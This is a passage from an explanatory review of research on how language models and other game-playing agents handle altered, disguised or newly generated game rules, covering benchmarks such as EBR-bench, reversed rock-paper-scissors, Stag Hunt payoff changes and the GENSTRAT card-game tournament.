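With only four observations, Astra did much worse on the altered laws than on the real ones. When it could choose its own experiments, it predicted results almost as well under the altered laws as under the real ones, but it rarely found the exact formula for an altered famous law. For a game player, accurate predictions would usually be enough to choose a good move.

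Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to familiar knowledge, and the results partly support this. Without any experiments, Astra accurately predicted 56.7% of the famous laws and none of their altered versions. When it chose its own experiments, altering the recent laws reduced its exact answers by less than 3 percentage points, while altering the famous ones reduced them by more than 60. But the researchers altered the two sets of laws in different ways, and some of the altered famous laws contain extra terms, so their formulas may be harder to find.

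The altered laws also took longer to learn. Successful runs on recent laws mostly took 3 to 6 experiments for the real versions and 9 to 64 for the altered ones. The simulations contain no random noise, so the delay did not come from the difficulty of telling a change from chance, as it could with a loaded die. The instructions also warned Astra that the simulated world's laws might differ from familiar ones, so it did not have to suspect a change unprompted.

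### Does practice help when the rulebook is available?

A player can know all the rules and still lack a good strategy. EBR-bench, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, tests this with Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game in which a single player explores a wilderness. Models get the rulebook but not a list of the 21 objectives that earn points. They play repeatedly and can take notes.

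Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that models did not improve over as many as 30 playthroughs. The models tried few of the available decks of cards, though the best deck might score twice as much as the worst. They also lost cards to avoidable "fatigue", which ends the day sooner. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points of fatigue per round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play.

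Later models improve with practice. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page compares models' scores after eight practice playthroughs with scores achieved without practice. As of October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained two or three.

According to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's page listing the researcher's reports, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one powerful card, which the best human player had also used. Epoch AI then banned the card. In its tests, the ban did not significantly change the scores of several other strong models, which had never learned to exploit the card. A rule change can thus ruin a strong strategy without affecting weaker ones.

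### What opponents reveal and hide

Only the Monopoly tests involve opponents. RAPid-Learn, SciGame and EBR-bench have none, and the kings and bosses in Learn2Play Bench are parts of the game that react in fixed ways. Opponents affect how much evidence a player gets, what the player gives up to get it, and what it means.

A player can get evidence of a change from its opponents' turns, without using its own. A Monopoly player throws the dice about six times per lap, so on its own it needs about five laps to see 30 rolls of one die. If it also watches three opponents, it needs less than a lap and a half. Opponents may also use a new action before the player knows it exists. But the Monopoly simulator does not show a player everything its opponents do.

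Testing a suspicion can be expensive if opponents react to the test. Suppose the payoff for mutual defection in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma has secretly risen from 1 to 20. Two players who always cooperate will never find out. If one of them starts defecting and continues, it will earn 1,990 points instead of 600 against either Tit for Tat or Grudger. If the payoff has not risen after all, the outcome depends on the opponent:

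- Against Tit for Tat, the player can defect twice and then return to cooperation. It earns 593 points, so the test costs only 7.
- Against Grudger, cooperation is over after the first defection. The player earns at most 109 points, so the test costs 491.

The test is therefore worthwhile against Tit for Tat even if the chance of a change is only 1%, but against Grudger the chance must exceed about 26%. If more matches will follow under the same rules, the player can wait until the last two rounds, when the player loses only 1 point by testing either opponent.

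Opponents can also make a rule change hard to detect. If fives secretly outrank aces in poker and one opponent knows it, that opponent will bet heavily on a pair of fives. If everyone else folds, nobody sees the cards, and the bets look like bluffing. In Monopoly, an opponent who suddenly pays more for railroads may have discovered that railroad rents have risen, or may just have changed its style of play.

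The player built by Thai and colleagues does not model its opponents' strategies, so it cannot use such clues or detect a change in how its opponents play. An experimenter could test a more capable player in two conditions, one in which the rents rise and the opponents know it, and one in which the opponents pay more for railroads under the old rules. If the player reported a change in the second condition, it would be correct under SAIL-ON's definition of novelty, which includes changes in opponents. But if it responded by raising its estimate of railroad rents, it would have mistaken a change in its opponents for a change in the rules.

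## Do language models follow the new rules or old habits?

A language model that plays badly even when its prompt states the new rules may have misread them, reasoned poorly from them, or fallen back on familiar play. Models from 2024 and early 2025 often fell back on familiar play when experimenters reversed a well-known rule. Newer models have played disguised versions of familiar games well, but those versions don't require a new strategy.

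### Separating misreading from habit

Suppose an experimenter reverses rock-paper-scissors, so that rock beats paper, paper beats scissors and scissors beats rock, and puts the new rules in the prompt. The opponent plays rock every round, and the model keeps playing paper and losing.

To find out why a model still plays paper, the experimenter can first ask it which move beats rock. If the model answers "paper", it has misread or ignored the new rule. If it answers "scissors", the experimenter can ask what to play against an opponent who is about to play rock, which takes one step of reasoning. A model that answers both questions correctly and still plays paper in the match is acting out of habit.

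The share of legal moves is a cruder check, because all three moves stay legal in the reversed game and a model that ignored the prompt would still score 100%. It is more useful when a rule change adds or removes moves.

An experimenter can also compare the effects of renaming the moves and changing the payoffs. Renaming the moves in a strategically equivalent game tests whether a model relies on the names, while changing the payoffs under the old names tests whether it relies on the old strategy. The reversed game only renames the moves, since swapping the words "rock" and "paper" restores the ordinary rules.

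A model may also interpret each rule correctly but fail to predict its consequences. In EngineLab, the study of chess variants described earlier, GPT-4o (a 2024 model, now several generations old) read descriptions of the rules and predicted which features of a position would matter most. Its rankings were almost unrelated to the measured ones (τ = +0.08, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship).

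### Rock-paper-scissors in reverse

In a study published in March 2026, Georgousis and colleagues tested six models on the reversed game: Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large. The models date from July 2024 to May 2025 and are all several generations old. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 played both with and without "thinking", a mode in which the model reasons at length before answering.

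The prompt listed the moves and the payoff for each outcome but didn't name the game. Before each round, the model also saw all earlier moves and payoffs. It received one of three instructions: just choose a move, think step by step, or consider several perspectives. Each instruction was also tested with majority voting, in which the model answered several times and its most common answer was used as its move. The models played five matches per condition, or two with majority voting, against copies of themselves and against simple programs.

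A match lasted 24 rounds, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. One program repeated a fixed cycle of moves, so a model that detected the cycle could win nearly every round. The table shows average scores against this program without majority voting.

| Model | Ordinary rules | Reversed rules | Reversed rules, told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 6.0 | −4.4 | −9.0 |
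| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.6 | −12.4 | 18.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 19.6 | 2.2 | 8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.2 | −2.6 | 15.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 19.2 | −7.2 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.8 | −7.4 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.8 | −7.4 | −8.2 |
| Mistral Large | 20.8 | −12.4 | −6.2 |

The negative scores are good evidence of habit. A confused model would win about as often as it lost and score near zero, while one that predicts its opponent's next move and gives the traditional answer will lose every time. Scores varied widely between matches, so some of these averages could be due to chance. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, DeepSeek R1, Llama and Mistral scored below zero under all six prompting methods.

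Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 went from losing to winning by large margins when told to think step by step. Both models could evidently work from the new rules, but did not do so reliably unless prompted. Thinking mode did not work as well as the instruction, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored lower with thinking mode on than with it off.

Mistral Large is the most extreme example of this habit. With majority voting and the plain instruction, it won every round of both matches under the ordinary rules. When the rules were reversed and the stakes between rock and paper tripled, it scored −40 in both matches, the worst possible result. It may have been repeating its own cycle of moves, which happened to fit the program's, rather than predicting what the program would play. It kept playing the same way through 24 straight losses, even though its prompt included every result.

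The reversal lowered scores much less against a program that counters the model's most frequent move. Without majority voting or special instructions, the average score across the eight rows fell from 8.6 to 6.5 against that program and from 14.8 to −6.5 against the cycling program.

### A bigger prize that leaves the old reply correct

Another version keeps the usual rules but makes paper's win over rock worth 3 points instead of 1. By the same reasoning as in the earlier 2-point example, players at equilibrium choose rock a fifth of the time, paper a fifth and scissors three fifths. Georgousis and colleagues expected rational players to favour the moves with higher rewards, but players at equilibrium favour scissors, the only move not involved in the 3-point win.

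A player facing a predictable opponent doesn't need to change its replies under the new payoffs, because paper is still the best reply to rock. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35 out of a possible 40 against the cycling program, which Georgousis and colleagues count as adaptation to the new payoffs. But a player who had never read the new payoffs could score 40 with the ordinary replies. The result shows that the model could exploit a pattern, but doesn't establish whether it noticed the change in payoffs.

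The other matches don't settle this either, because two copies of a model with the same prompt average zero against each other however they play, and any strategy averages zero against a program that plays the equilibrium.

### From the Prisoner's Dilemma to the Stag Hunt

The Prisoner's Dilemma matches lasted 16 rounds, with baseline payoffs of *T* = 6, *R* = 4, *P* = 2 and *S* = 1. The payoff change swapped *T* and *R*, so players earned 6 points each for mutual cooperation and 4 for defecting against a cooperator. This produces a Stag Hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. A player now does best by matching the other's move, whereas under the baseline payoffs defecting was always the best reply.

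A second version kept the baseline payoffs and renamed the moves "stag" and "hare". A third changed both the payoffs and the names, so it differs most from the baseline, but it is a standard Stag Hunt, which probably appeared in the models' training data.

The table shows how often models cooperated with copies of themselves when they received no special instructions, to the nearest 10%.

| Model | Baseline | New names | New payoffs | Both |
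|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30% | 20% | 70% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 0% | 10% | 70% | 90% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Mistral Large | 80% | 60% | 80% | 100% |

These figures assume that the published captions for "new names" and "both" are swapped. Sixteen rounds of mutual cooperation earn 64 points with the baseline payoffs and 96 with the Stag Hunt payoffs, yet the table captioned as changing only the names contains many scores of 96. Georgousis and colleagues report that new names alone made the models much slower to understand some opponents, but with the captions exchanged, most of that delay occurs in the version that also changes the payoffs.

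They also treat the many perfect scores of 96 as evidence that models responded to the new incentives. But the models in the first row cooperated in every round before and after the change, so their scores rose from 64 to 96 only because cooperation earned more points. Claude Sonnet 4 in thinking mode provides better evidence. It never cooperated in the baseline but cooperated about 70% of the time under the new payoffs, even though the moves had the same names.

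DeepSeek R1 mostly kept defecting. Caution is a weak explanation, because with these payoffs cooperating earns more on average than defecting (3.5 points compared with 3) even if the partner decides by tossing a coin. For Mistral, the names "stag" and "hare" seem to have lowered cooperation with the baseline payoffs and raised it with the Stag Hunt payoffs, as one would expect from a model that plays more confidently when names and payoffs form a familiar game.

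### An opponent that stays the same

One program alternated between defecting and cooperating whatever the payoffs, so playing against it is the clearest test of whether a model changes its strategy. The best response is to defect in every round under the baseline payoffs, but to match the program's next move under the Stag Hunt payoffs. A perfect player earns 64 points in either case.

| Player | Baseline payoffs | Stag Hunt payoffs |
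|---|---|---|
| Best response | 64 | 64 |
| Always defects | 64 | 48 |
| Tit for Tat | 56 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 63.4 | 48.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 62.6 | 47.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 54.2 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.0 | 51.4 |
| Mistral Large | 53.8 | 44.2 |

DeepSeek R1 went from nearly perfect play to the score of a player who always defects, and it defected about 90% of the time in both games. With majority voting and the instruction to consider several perspectives, Mistral Large scored 56 and then 40, the same as Tit for Tat, which copies the program's last move and so is always one move behind.

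No model did well under the new payoffs. Of the 48 combinations of model and prompting method, only two averaged more than the 56 points a player could earn by cooperating in every round.

Habit may not be the whole explanation, since playing well under the new payoffs also takes more skill. In the baseline, a player can earn 64 points without noticing that the program alternates. But Claude Sonnet 4 easily exploited a longer cycle in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, so an inability to spot patterns is a less likely cause in its case.

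### When the payoffs change the opponent too

Georgousis and colleagues call another of their programs "tit-for-tat", but it plays whatever would have earned the most against the model's last move. With the baseline payoffs, it always defects. With the Stag Hunt payoffs, it copies the model's last move, so changing the rules also changed how the opponent played.

A model could earn at least 91 points against this copying program by cooperating throughout. With the step-by-step instruction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 averaged 46.8 points (standard deviation 27.5). These results are consistent with one match of 96 points and four of about 34.5. In most matches the model probably met an early defection, defected in return, and never restored cooperation. This looks like short-sighted reasoning, because defecting is the right reply to a defector in any single round.

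Two of the study's other measures are harder to interpret. "Opponent comprehension", also a relative score, is the first round after which the model earns at least as much as its opponent in 90% of the remaining rounds. In either game, a player who always defects earns at least as much as its opponent in every round, so it appears to comprehend every opponent from the start. "Efficiency" divides points by the number of tokens (pieces of text) used, so multiplying every payoff by 10 would make a model look ten times as efficient.

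In the Prisoner's Dilemma games, at least 99% of every model's moves were valid, and the few errors were mostly in formatting. Illegal moves therefore explain almost none of these results.

### Ten times the stakes

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number should make no difference to a player who cares only about the payoffs. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) found that it changed how language models played. The main models tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, are several generations old.

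The models played ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas in which they tried to keep their penalties low. If both players cooperated, each received 2 penalty points, and if both defected, each received 6. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the cooperator 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by 0.1, 1 or 10, called the moves "Option A" and "Option B", and ran 1,800 games in five languages.

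Every model cooperated more at the two higher stakes than at the lowest, and the models as a group showed the same pattern in every language. Claude 3.5 Haiku's cooperation rate rose by about 25 percentage points, mostly between the lowest and the middle stakes. GPT-4o's rate started lower and rose more, while Mistral Large's hardly changed. Huynh and colleagues report that three smaller open-weight models also became more cooperative as the stakes rose.

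They contrast this with an evolutionary model in which successful strategies spread through a population and higher stakes favour defection. They attribute the difference to alignment training and to human patterns of reasoning in the training data. But the evolutionary model is a doubtful standard for judging whether a language model understood its prompt. Scaling the payoffs matters in the evolutionary model because larger payoff differences count for more relative to chance, whereas a player who only minimises its own penalty should ignore the scale.

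The language models may also have had other aims. The prompts gave each player a "cooperative" or a "selfish" personality, and a larger penalty could outweigh that instruction. People also respond to the size of the stakes in such experiments, and a model trained on human writing may imitate them. The models may instead have treated a penalty of 0.2 as too small to matter. An experimenter could test this last explanation by stating the same penalty in different units, such as 24 months instead of 2 years.

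The models did respond to at least one rule in the prompt, the number of rounds. Under most conditions, they defected more in the last two rounds.

### Tic-tac-toe as a river crossing

*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, August 2026) reports that newer models depend much less on familiar wording. The study tested nine models on disguised versions of tic-tac-toe and Nim that left the underlying games unchanged. The strongest models were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2.

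One disguised version of tic-tac-toe replaces the board with the numbers 1 to 9. Players take turns claiming a number, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The numbers fit into a 3 × 3 square in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, so claiming a number is the same as marking a cell. A harder version adds 5 to every number, which raises the target to 30. In a third version, players choose the lengths of their jumps across a river 15 units wide and must cross in exactly three jumps.

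Each model played 100 games of each version against an opponent that never makes a mistake. The table shows how often six of the models chose an optimal move, excluding positions where every move was equally good. The last two columns show how often the summaries of their reasoning mentioned tic-tac-toe.

| Model | Ordinary game | Sum to 30 | River | Named it: sum to 30 | Named it: river |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
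| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 78.5% | 84.4% | 42.4% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 99.1% | 70.3% | 25.6% | 18.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 98.6% | 72.1% | 63.3% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 43.5% | 71.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82.7% | 97.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7% | 93.7% | 95.9% | 27.7% | 76.4% |

The three strongest models played disguised versions of the game about as well as the ordinary one. Some of the weaker models had trouble with particular disguises, but no single disguise was hard for all of them. Results for Nim were similar. The strongest models still played almost perfectly even when the piles of stones became light bulbs to dim, targets to fill or characters to rescue.

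The models used more reasoning to get these results. GPT-5.4 produced about 800 tokens per move in the ordinary game and 3,600 in the river version. Models with less room to reason might have done worse. Even in the ordinary game, reducing GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort from high to low cut its rate of optimal moves from 92.2% to 75.8%, whereas none of the disguises lowered that rate.

Rada and Lisý argue that the remaining mistakes come more from reasoning during play than from faulty memory. Their best example is Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which named tic-tac-toe in only a quarter of its reasoning summaries for the version that sums to 30, but chose an optimal move 99% of the time. Its results in the river version support the argument less well, because it rarely named the game there and played much worse. A model can also recognise a game without naming it. A more direct test would compare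 one model's moves in one disguise when it recognises the game and when it doesn't.

Even in ordinary tic-tac-toe, illegal moves by GPT-OSS 120B ended 8 of its 100 games against the perfect opponent and 23 against a weaker one. Rada and Lisý suggest that the weaker opponent's mistakes led to unusual positions. Rule changes also lead to unusual positions, so a rise in illegal moves doesn't prove that a model has misunderstood the new rules.

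An experimenter also needs to know how well the model plays under the original rules. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 lost all 30 of their games of ordinary Connect Four against a search program, so an experimenter would learn little about the effect of a rule change from a loss in an altered version.

### Why a disguise is not a rule change

A model that recognises a disguised game can translate the position into the familiar form, recall the right move and translate it back, so its old habits help. After a real rule change, the same habits can produce the wrong move.

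Nim is a simple example. Players take turns removing any number of stones from one pile, and in Rada and Lisý's version whoever takes the last stone loses. Suppose one pile has four stones and another has one. The right move is to take all four, which leaves the opponent with the last stone. If the experimenter changes the rule so that taking the last stone wins, that move loses immediately, and the right move is to take three, leaving two piles of one. A model that passes every disguise test could still take all four after the rule change.

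With larger piles, good play is mostly the same under both rules, so an experimenter would have to look at endings like this one to tell whether the model was following the new rule.

Reversed rock-paper-scissors falls between a disguise and a real change of strategy. It is strategically equivalent to the ordinary game, but it gives the familiar words conflicting roles. The river story removes those words, so there is less to mislead the model. This difference could explain why the older models failed one test and the newer ones passed the other, even if newer models are no better at resisting habit. Testing the newer models on the reversed game would help to check this explanation.

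### Memory can create new habits

Some agents also store lessons from their own games. Rada and Lisý built one in which GPT-5 nano reviews each finished game, evaluates every move separately and periodically condenses its conclusions into about twenty general rules. After 100 practice games of tic-tac-toe, this agent drew 86.8% of its games against the perfect opponent. An agent with a simpler memory, which labelled every move by the result of the game, drew 81.8%.

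Those experiments kept the rules of tic-tac-toe fixed. If getting three in a row lost the game instead of winning it, much of the stored advice would be wrong. The agent is designed to drop advice that new results contradict, but it would have to play some games under the new rules first. Experimenters should compare such an agent with a copy whose memory is empty, to separate habits the model learned in training from those the agent picked up by playing.

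## Is it better to alter a known game or to generate a new one?

To test how a player copes with unfamiliar rules, an experimenter can change a rule in a known game or have a program invent a game that nobody has played. With an altered game, the experimenter can compare scores under the old and new rules and attribute any difference to the rule that changed. An altered game can also show whether the player keeps its old habits when the incentives change, as in the counterfactual payoff tests on language models. A generated game has no earlier version for comparison, so if a player does badly, the game may be hard, the player may be weak, or the rulebook may be confusing.

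The main argument for generating new games is that it reduces the risk of contamination, the presence of test material, or something close to it, in a model's training data. In *Cards Against Contamination*, Alrashed, Wang and Orabona (2026) found the text adventure Zork in C4, a large collection of web text used for training. Published variants of famous games may also be in training data. A model trained on good advice about a variant may play it well without working anything out from the rules. A newly generated game is very unlikely to have appeared anywhere before, and the generator can produce harder games when models master the current set.

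### General game playing and its critics

The idea of testing players on many games is much older than language models. *Regular Games* (2025) traces general game playing, in which one program must play any game it is given, back to a 1968 paper by Pitrat. An annual competition ran from 2005 to 2016, with game rules written in a logical notation called the Game Description Language. Programs in this field receive either such rules or a ready-made simulator.

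Researchers can also test agents on existing games that most people have never played. Li and colleagues built 360 games from rule descriptions on Wikipedia, including Achi, a board game from Ghana, to test their automatically written game-playing programs. However, a language model trained on Wikipedia has probably read the rules of these games.

Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024), in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, argue that general game playing no longer serves as a test of general intelligence. General game-playing programs almost always have an accurate model of the game, so much of the problem is solved before play begins. They propose games in which the transitions, rewards, actions and observations can change abruptly at any point, as in DARPA's example of chess rules that change mid-game. Knightian uncertainty is named after the economist Frank Knight,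 who distinguished risks with known probabilities from uncertainty without them.

Their suggested benchmark tests a player trained on chess, first on chess variants and then on entirely different games such as poker or backgammon. The player gets no simulator, only about five to ten demonstration games.

The criticism fits search programs better than language models, which have to work out for themselves what written rules imply. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave models the formal rules of 35 games and asked them to predict positions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, got the next position exactly right 96% of the time but the position after five moves only 73% of the time, so having the rules did not give it a reliable simulator.

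Samothrakis and colleagues propose an alternative that is hard to carry out in full. They want players who don't know which games are possible, but a benchmark's organisers have to prepare some list of games, and developers can train on anything that resembles it.

The Scientific American opinion article *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange* describes a "Gardner test", named after the puzzle columnist Martin Gardner. In this test, the player is instead given new rules in plain English at the start of the game and must follow them exactly.

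### How GENSTRAT draws a game

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) comes close to that test with a program that generates two-player, zero-sum card games with betting and hidden information. Kuhn poker and Leduc poker are simple games in this family. The program first draws a sequence of phases, such as betting, an auction or a round of simultaneous choices, with conditions that decide which phase comes next. It then draws the deck, the hand sizes, the scoring rules and other details. Each component has its own rule text, and the program joins these texts into a rulebook. Anyone with the seed (a single number) and the stored settings can recreate the game.

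Many random combinations play badly, so the program simulates 2,000 deals of each game with random moves. It rejects a game if any of these is true:

- Players make more than ten moves each on average.
- One seat wins more than 65% of the deals that have a winner.
- More than 40% of the conditions are nearly always true or nearly always false.
- More than 20% of the phases occur in fewer than 5% of deals.
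- Some branch of the rules can never take effect.

Of 12,351 seeds, 2,000 passed. Shadarevian and colleagues then selected 50 games that were as different from one another as possible.

Seed 4643 is one of the harder ones. The deck has eight cards: the ten, jack, queen and king of two suits. Each player starts with ten chips, puts three in the pot and gets three private cards. Between two rounds of betting, players can peek at one of the opponent's cards. This carries a 50% risk of having to pay a chip. Each player also draws another card between the rounds. Later phases may include a simultaneous choice between "Press", "Hold" and "Bluff", and a chance to swap cards.

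A generated game can also conflict with old habits. In one such game, the hand with the highest total wins, but each king loses 3 points and a pair of jacks gains 3. A king is therefore worth 10, the same as a ten, and two jacks (25) beat two queens (24). A player who values these cards as in ordinary poker will misjudge its hand.

### Five measures of complexity

Shadarevian and colleagues measured each game by simulating simple players, without using any results from language models.

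- State space is the number of different situations that players meet in 3,000 random deals, on a logarithmic scale.
- Temporal contingency is how much the comparison between a player's moves depends on later play and unseen cards.
- Opponent dependence is how much that comparison changes from one opponent to another.
- Information is how much a searching player gains by taking its own cards into account when it plans.
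- Precision is how much a player loses by choosing a move close to the best one, such as a slightly larger bet.

Temporal contingency mattered most. It is the share of the variation in a decision's results that comes from the interaction between the move and the future. Suppose two futures are equally likely. If betting earns 3 chips in one and 1 in the other, while checking earns 2 and 0, betting is better by 1 chip in both futures, so the decision scores 0. If betting earns 3 in one and −1 in the other, while checking earns 1 in both, the better move depends on the future. Half of the variation then comes from the interaction, so the decision scores 0.5.

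Hidden cards alone can produce a high score, even though the measure's name suggests planning. Shadarevian and colleagues point out that guessing the result of a hidden coin toss, which involves no planning, would score 1.

### The tournament

Nine language models played in April and May 2026, and three more joined in September. Every match was a single deal, and the models had no memory of earlier deals. Each pair of models played every deal twice, swapping seats so neither could benefit from better cards. The tournament produced 40,412 usable matches.

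The difference between two models' strengths in the table estimates their average margin, which is the chips one gains minus the chips the other gains. For example, GPT-5.4's predicted margin over Llama 3.3 70B is 3.20 chips, and the actual margin was 3.22.

| Model | Strength, chips per game | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 0.72 | 0.52 to 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.64 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
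| Gemini 3.8 Flash (September) | 0.63 | 0.42 to 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.63 | 0.56 to 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.34 to 0.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.16 | 0.08 to 0.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.05 | −0.03 to 0.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | −0.47 | −0.56 to −0.39 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.64 to −0.47 |
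| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 |

The order of the top four is uncertain. The September models have wider intervals because each met only three to five opponents.

Harder games separated the models more clearly. The gap between the best and worst model was 3.3 chips across all 50 games and 5.6 on the eight most complex. Shadarevian and colleagues weighted their complexity score to bring out differences between models, so some widening was expected. But the gap was also 5.2 chips on the eight games with the highest temporal contingency, which were chosen without using model results. Larger stakes explain part of the increase. After adjusting for stakes, the gap on the eight most complex games was 1.35 times the overall gap instead of 1.7 times.

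The best model can still lose because a weak opponent plays badly. In one three-card game, GPT-6 Astra worked out an equilibrium strategy that sometimes bluffs. Llama called every bluff, and Astra lost six chips each time. Astra finished well below average in that game.

### Perfect play and unseen games

The strengths in the table add up to zero by construction, so they only measure how well the models play relative to one another. To test how well they play in absolute terms, Shadarevian and colleagues computed equilibrium strategies for 27 of the 50 games and had ten models play against them. The five frontier models broke even on average (−0.004 chips per deal, interval −0.24 to 0.28), while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal.

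Breaking even against an equilibrium strategy doesn't prove that a player is safe from exploitation, because such a strategy does not punish every weakness, as the altered rock-paper-scissors showed. Where good play requires randomness, the strongest models nearly always gave the same answer when asked the same question ten times. This predictability was a small weakness. If a model played perfectly otherwise, a best-responding opponent could gain about 0.06 chips per deal from the top models and 0.13 from the weakest.

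GPT-6 Astra chose a move with zero regret in 99.1% of the decisions that the researchers could score. They could not measure regret in the unsolved games, most of which are too large to solve on one machine. The unsolved games include most of the hardest ones, where the models differ most.

The tournament also predicted results on games that no model had played. On ten new games from the generator, the models' ranking closely matched predictions fixed in advance (rank correlation 0.96). On ten generated card games without betting, the correlation with the leaderboard was 0.83. Six other games were even less similar to those in the tournament: three card games, a board game with hidden information, a market and a contract negotiation. The correlation ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 for individual games and was 0.95 for all six together.

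Shadarevian and colleagues tested whether general capability could explain why the GENSTRAT ranking predicts the combined results of the six games. They measured general capability with LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes for the answers they prefer, which had a correlation of 0.72 with those results. After they controlled for LMArena, the GENSTRAT ranking still predicted the results (partial correlation 0.90, interval 0.34 to 1.00). This is good evidence that the tournament measures something other than popularity with users. Controlling for a mathematics or programming leaderboard would be a harder test, since those tasks also reward careful reasoning.

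### Keeping part of the game secret

Alrashed and colleagues protect their test, TCG-Bench, by hiding some of the rules. It is a trading card game in which each player tries to reduce the other's ten life points to zero. The game's software is public, but the 30 cards used for evaluation are private. If the cards leak, the organisers can replace them without changing the rest of the game.

A stronger opponent can also make the test harder without making the game less familiar. The opponent tries each legal move in *k* random continuations and picks the one that wins most often. With no change to the rules, the 17 tested models' average win rate fell from 35.8% at *k* = 1 to 2.5% at *k* = 1,000.

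Alrashed and colleagues trained a small model, SmolLM3-3B, on 2,000 examples of expert play mixed with 8,000 unrelated examples to show how much exposure to a game matters. Its win rate rose from 16% to 30%. They conclude that varying the details of a game offers little protection if its strategic structure is public. But the structure of TCG-Bench is also public, and they have released an open set of cards that anyone can train on.

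Some of that rise may also come from the model learning the reply format rather than better strategy. The 16% was measured before any extra training, and a reply in the wrong format counts as a random move. For a larger model, Qwen3-235B, reading the replies more leniently alone raised the win rate from about 20% to 33% at *k* = 2.

Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) goes further and hides which game it uses. The test has 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, each with a single best move. Epoch AI doesn't publish the prompt or any positions or transcripts, so that developers can't prepare for this particular game. The method is otherwise much like Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles*, which uses 100 newly generated chess positions. The secrecy means that readers can't check the rules or find out how models do in the ordinary version of the game, which only the organisers can identify.

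Secret games also become less secret with use. A model has to see the rules to play, so testing it through a company's servers sends the rules to that company.

### What can each method miss?

An experimenter can check directly whether a model recognises a game. *OmniGameArena* (2026) describes 12 newly built video games and a test in which a model sees screenshots and tries to name each game and explain how it works. The model recognised games from older benchmarks much more often than the new ones. But failing to name a game doesn't prove that the game is unfamiliar, because the model may still know a similar one.

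Training on similar problems can raise a model's scores substantially. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, trained the model Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Its accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. It did not improve on a related benchmark, but this is weak evidence that the skill was narrow, because its accuracy there was close to guessing. In a programming test, the gains did carry over to a second benchmark.

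Training on many GENSTRAT games could likewise improve a model's play on new seeds without making it better at other games. The games have a lot in common. All have two players and betting, none lasts long under random play, and players get a list of legal moves every turn. Because of that list, the tournament doesn't test whether models can follow the rules unaided, as the Gardner test would. Comparing new seeds with games from outside the generator, as Shadarevian and colleagues did, should expose narrow training if anyone attempts it.

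Difficulty with hard rules can also be mistaken for difficulty with unfamiliar ones. In the study by Świechowski and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on games with long chains of rules that depend on one another. Its success at predicting five moves ahead also fell from 73% to 64% when random strings replaced the meaningful names in the rules, and to 52% when unrelated English words replaced them, although the logic of the games stayed the same. In GENSTRAT, rulebooks run from about 8,600 to 39,000 characters, and length accounts for more than half of Llama's extra losses in games with many possible situations.

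Generated rulebooks can be wrong, too. An audit found that 34 of the 50 GENSTRAT rulebooks left out or misstated some detail. These errors had little effect on the ranking, since no model moved by more than one place in reruns with corrected rules.

Finally, models can still rely on old expectations when the rules are new. Świechowski and colleagues tested a game about farmers who trade goods. Its rules had an accidental gap and, taken literally, made players lose their other goods whenever they bought a new kind. The models predicted positions as if players kept those goods. Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the gap when asked directly whether the rules contained mistakes, but it had corrected the rules without saying so while applying them.

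### Matched pairs that differ in one rule

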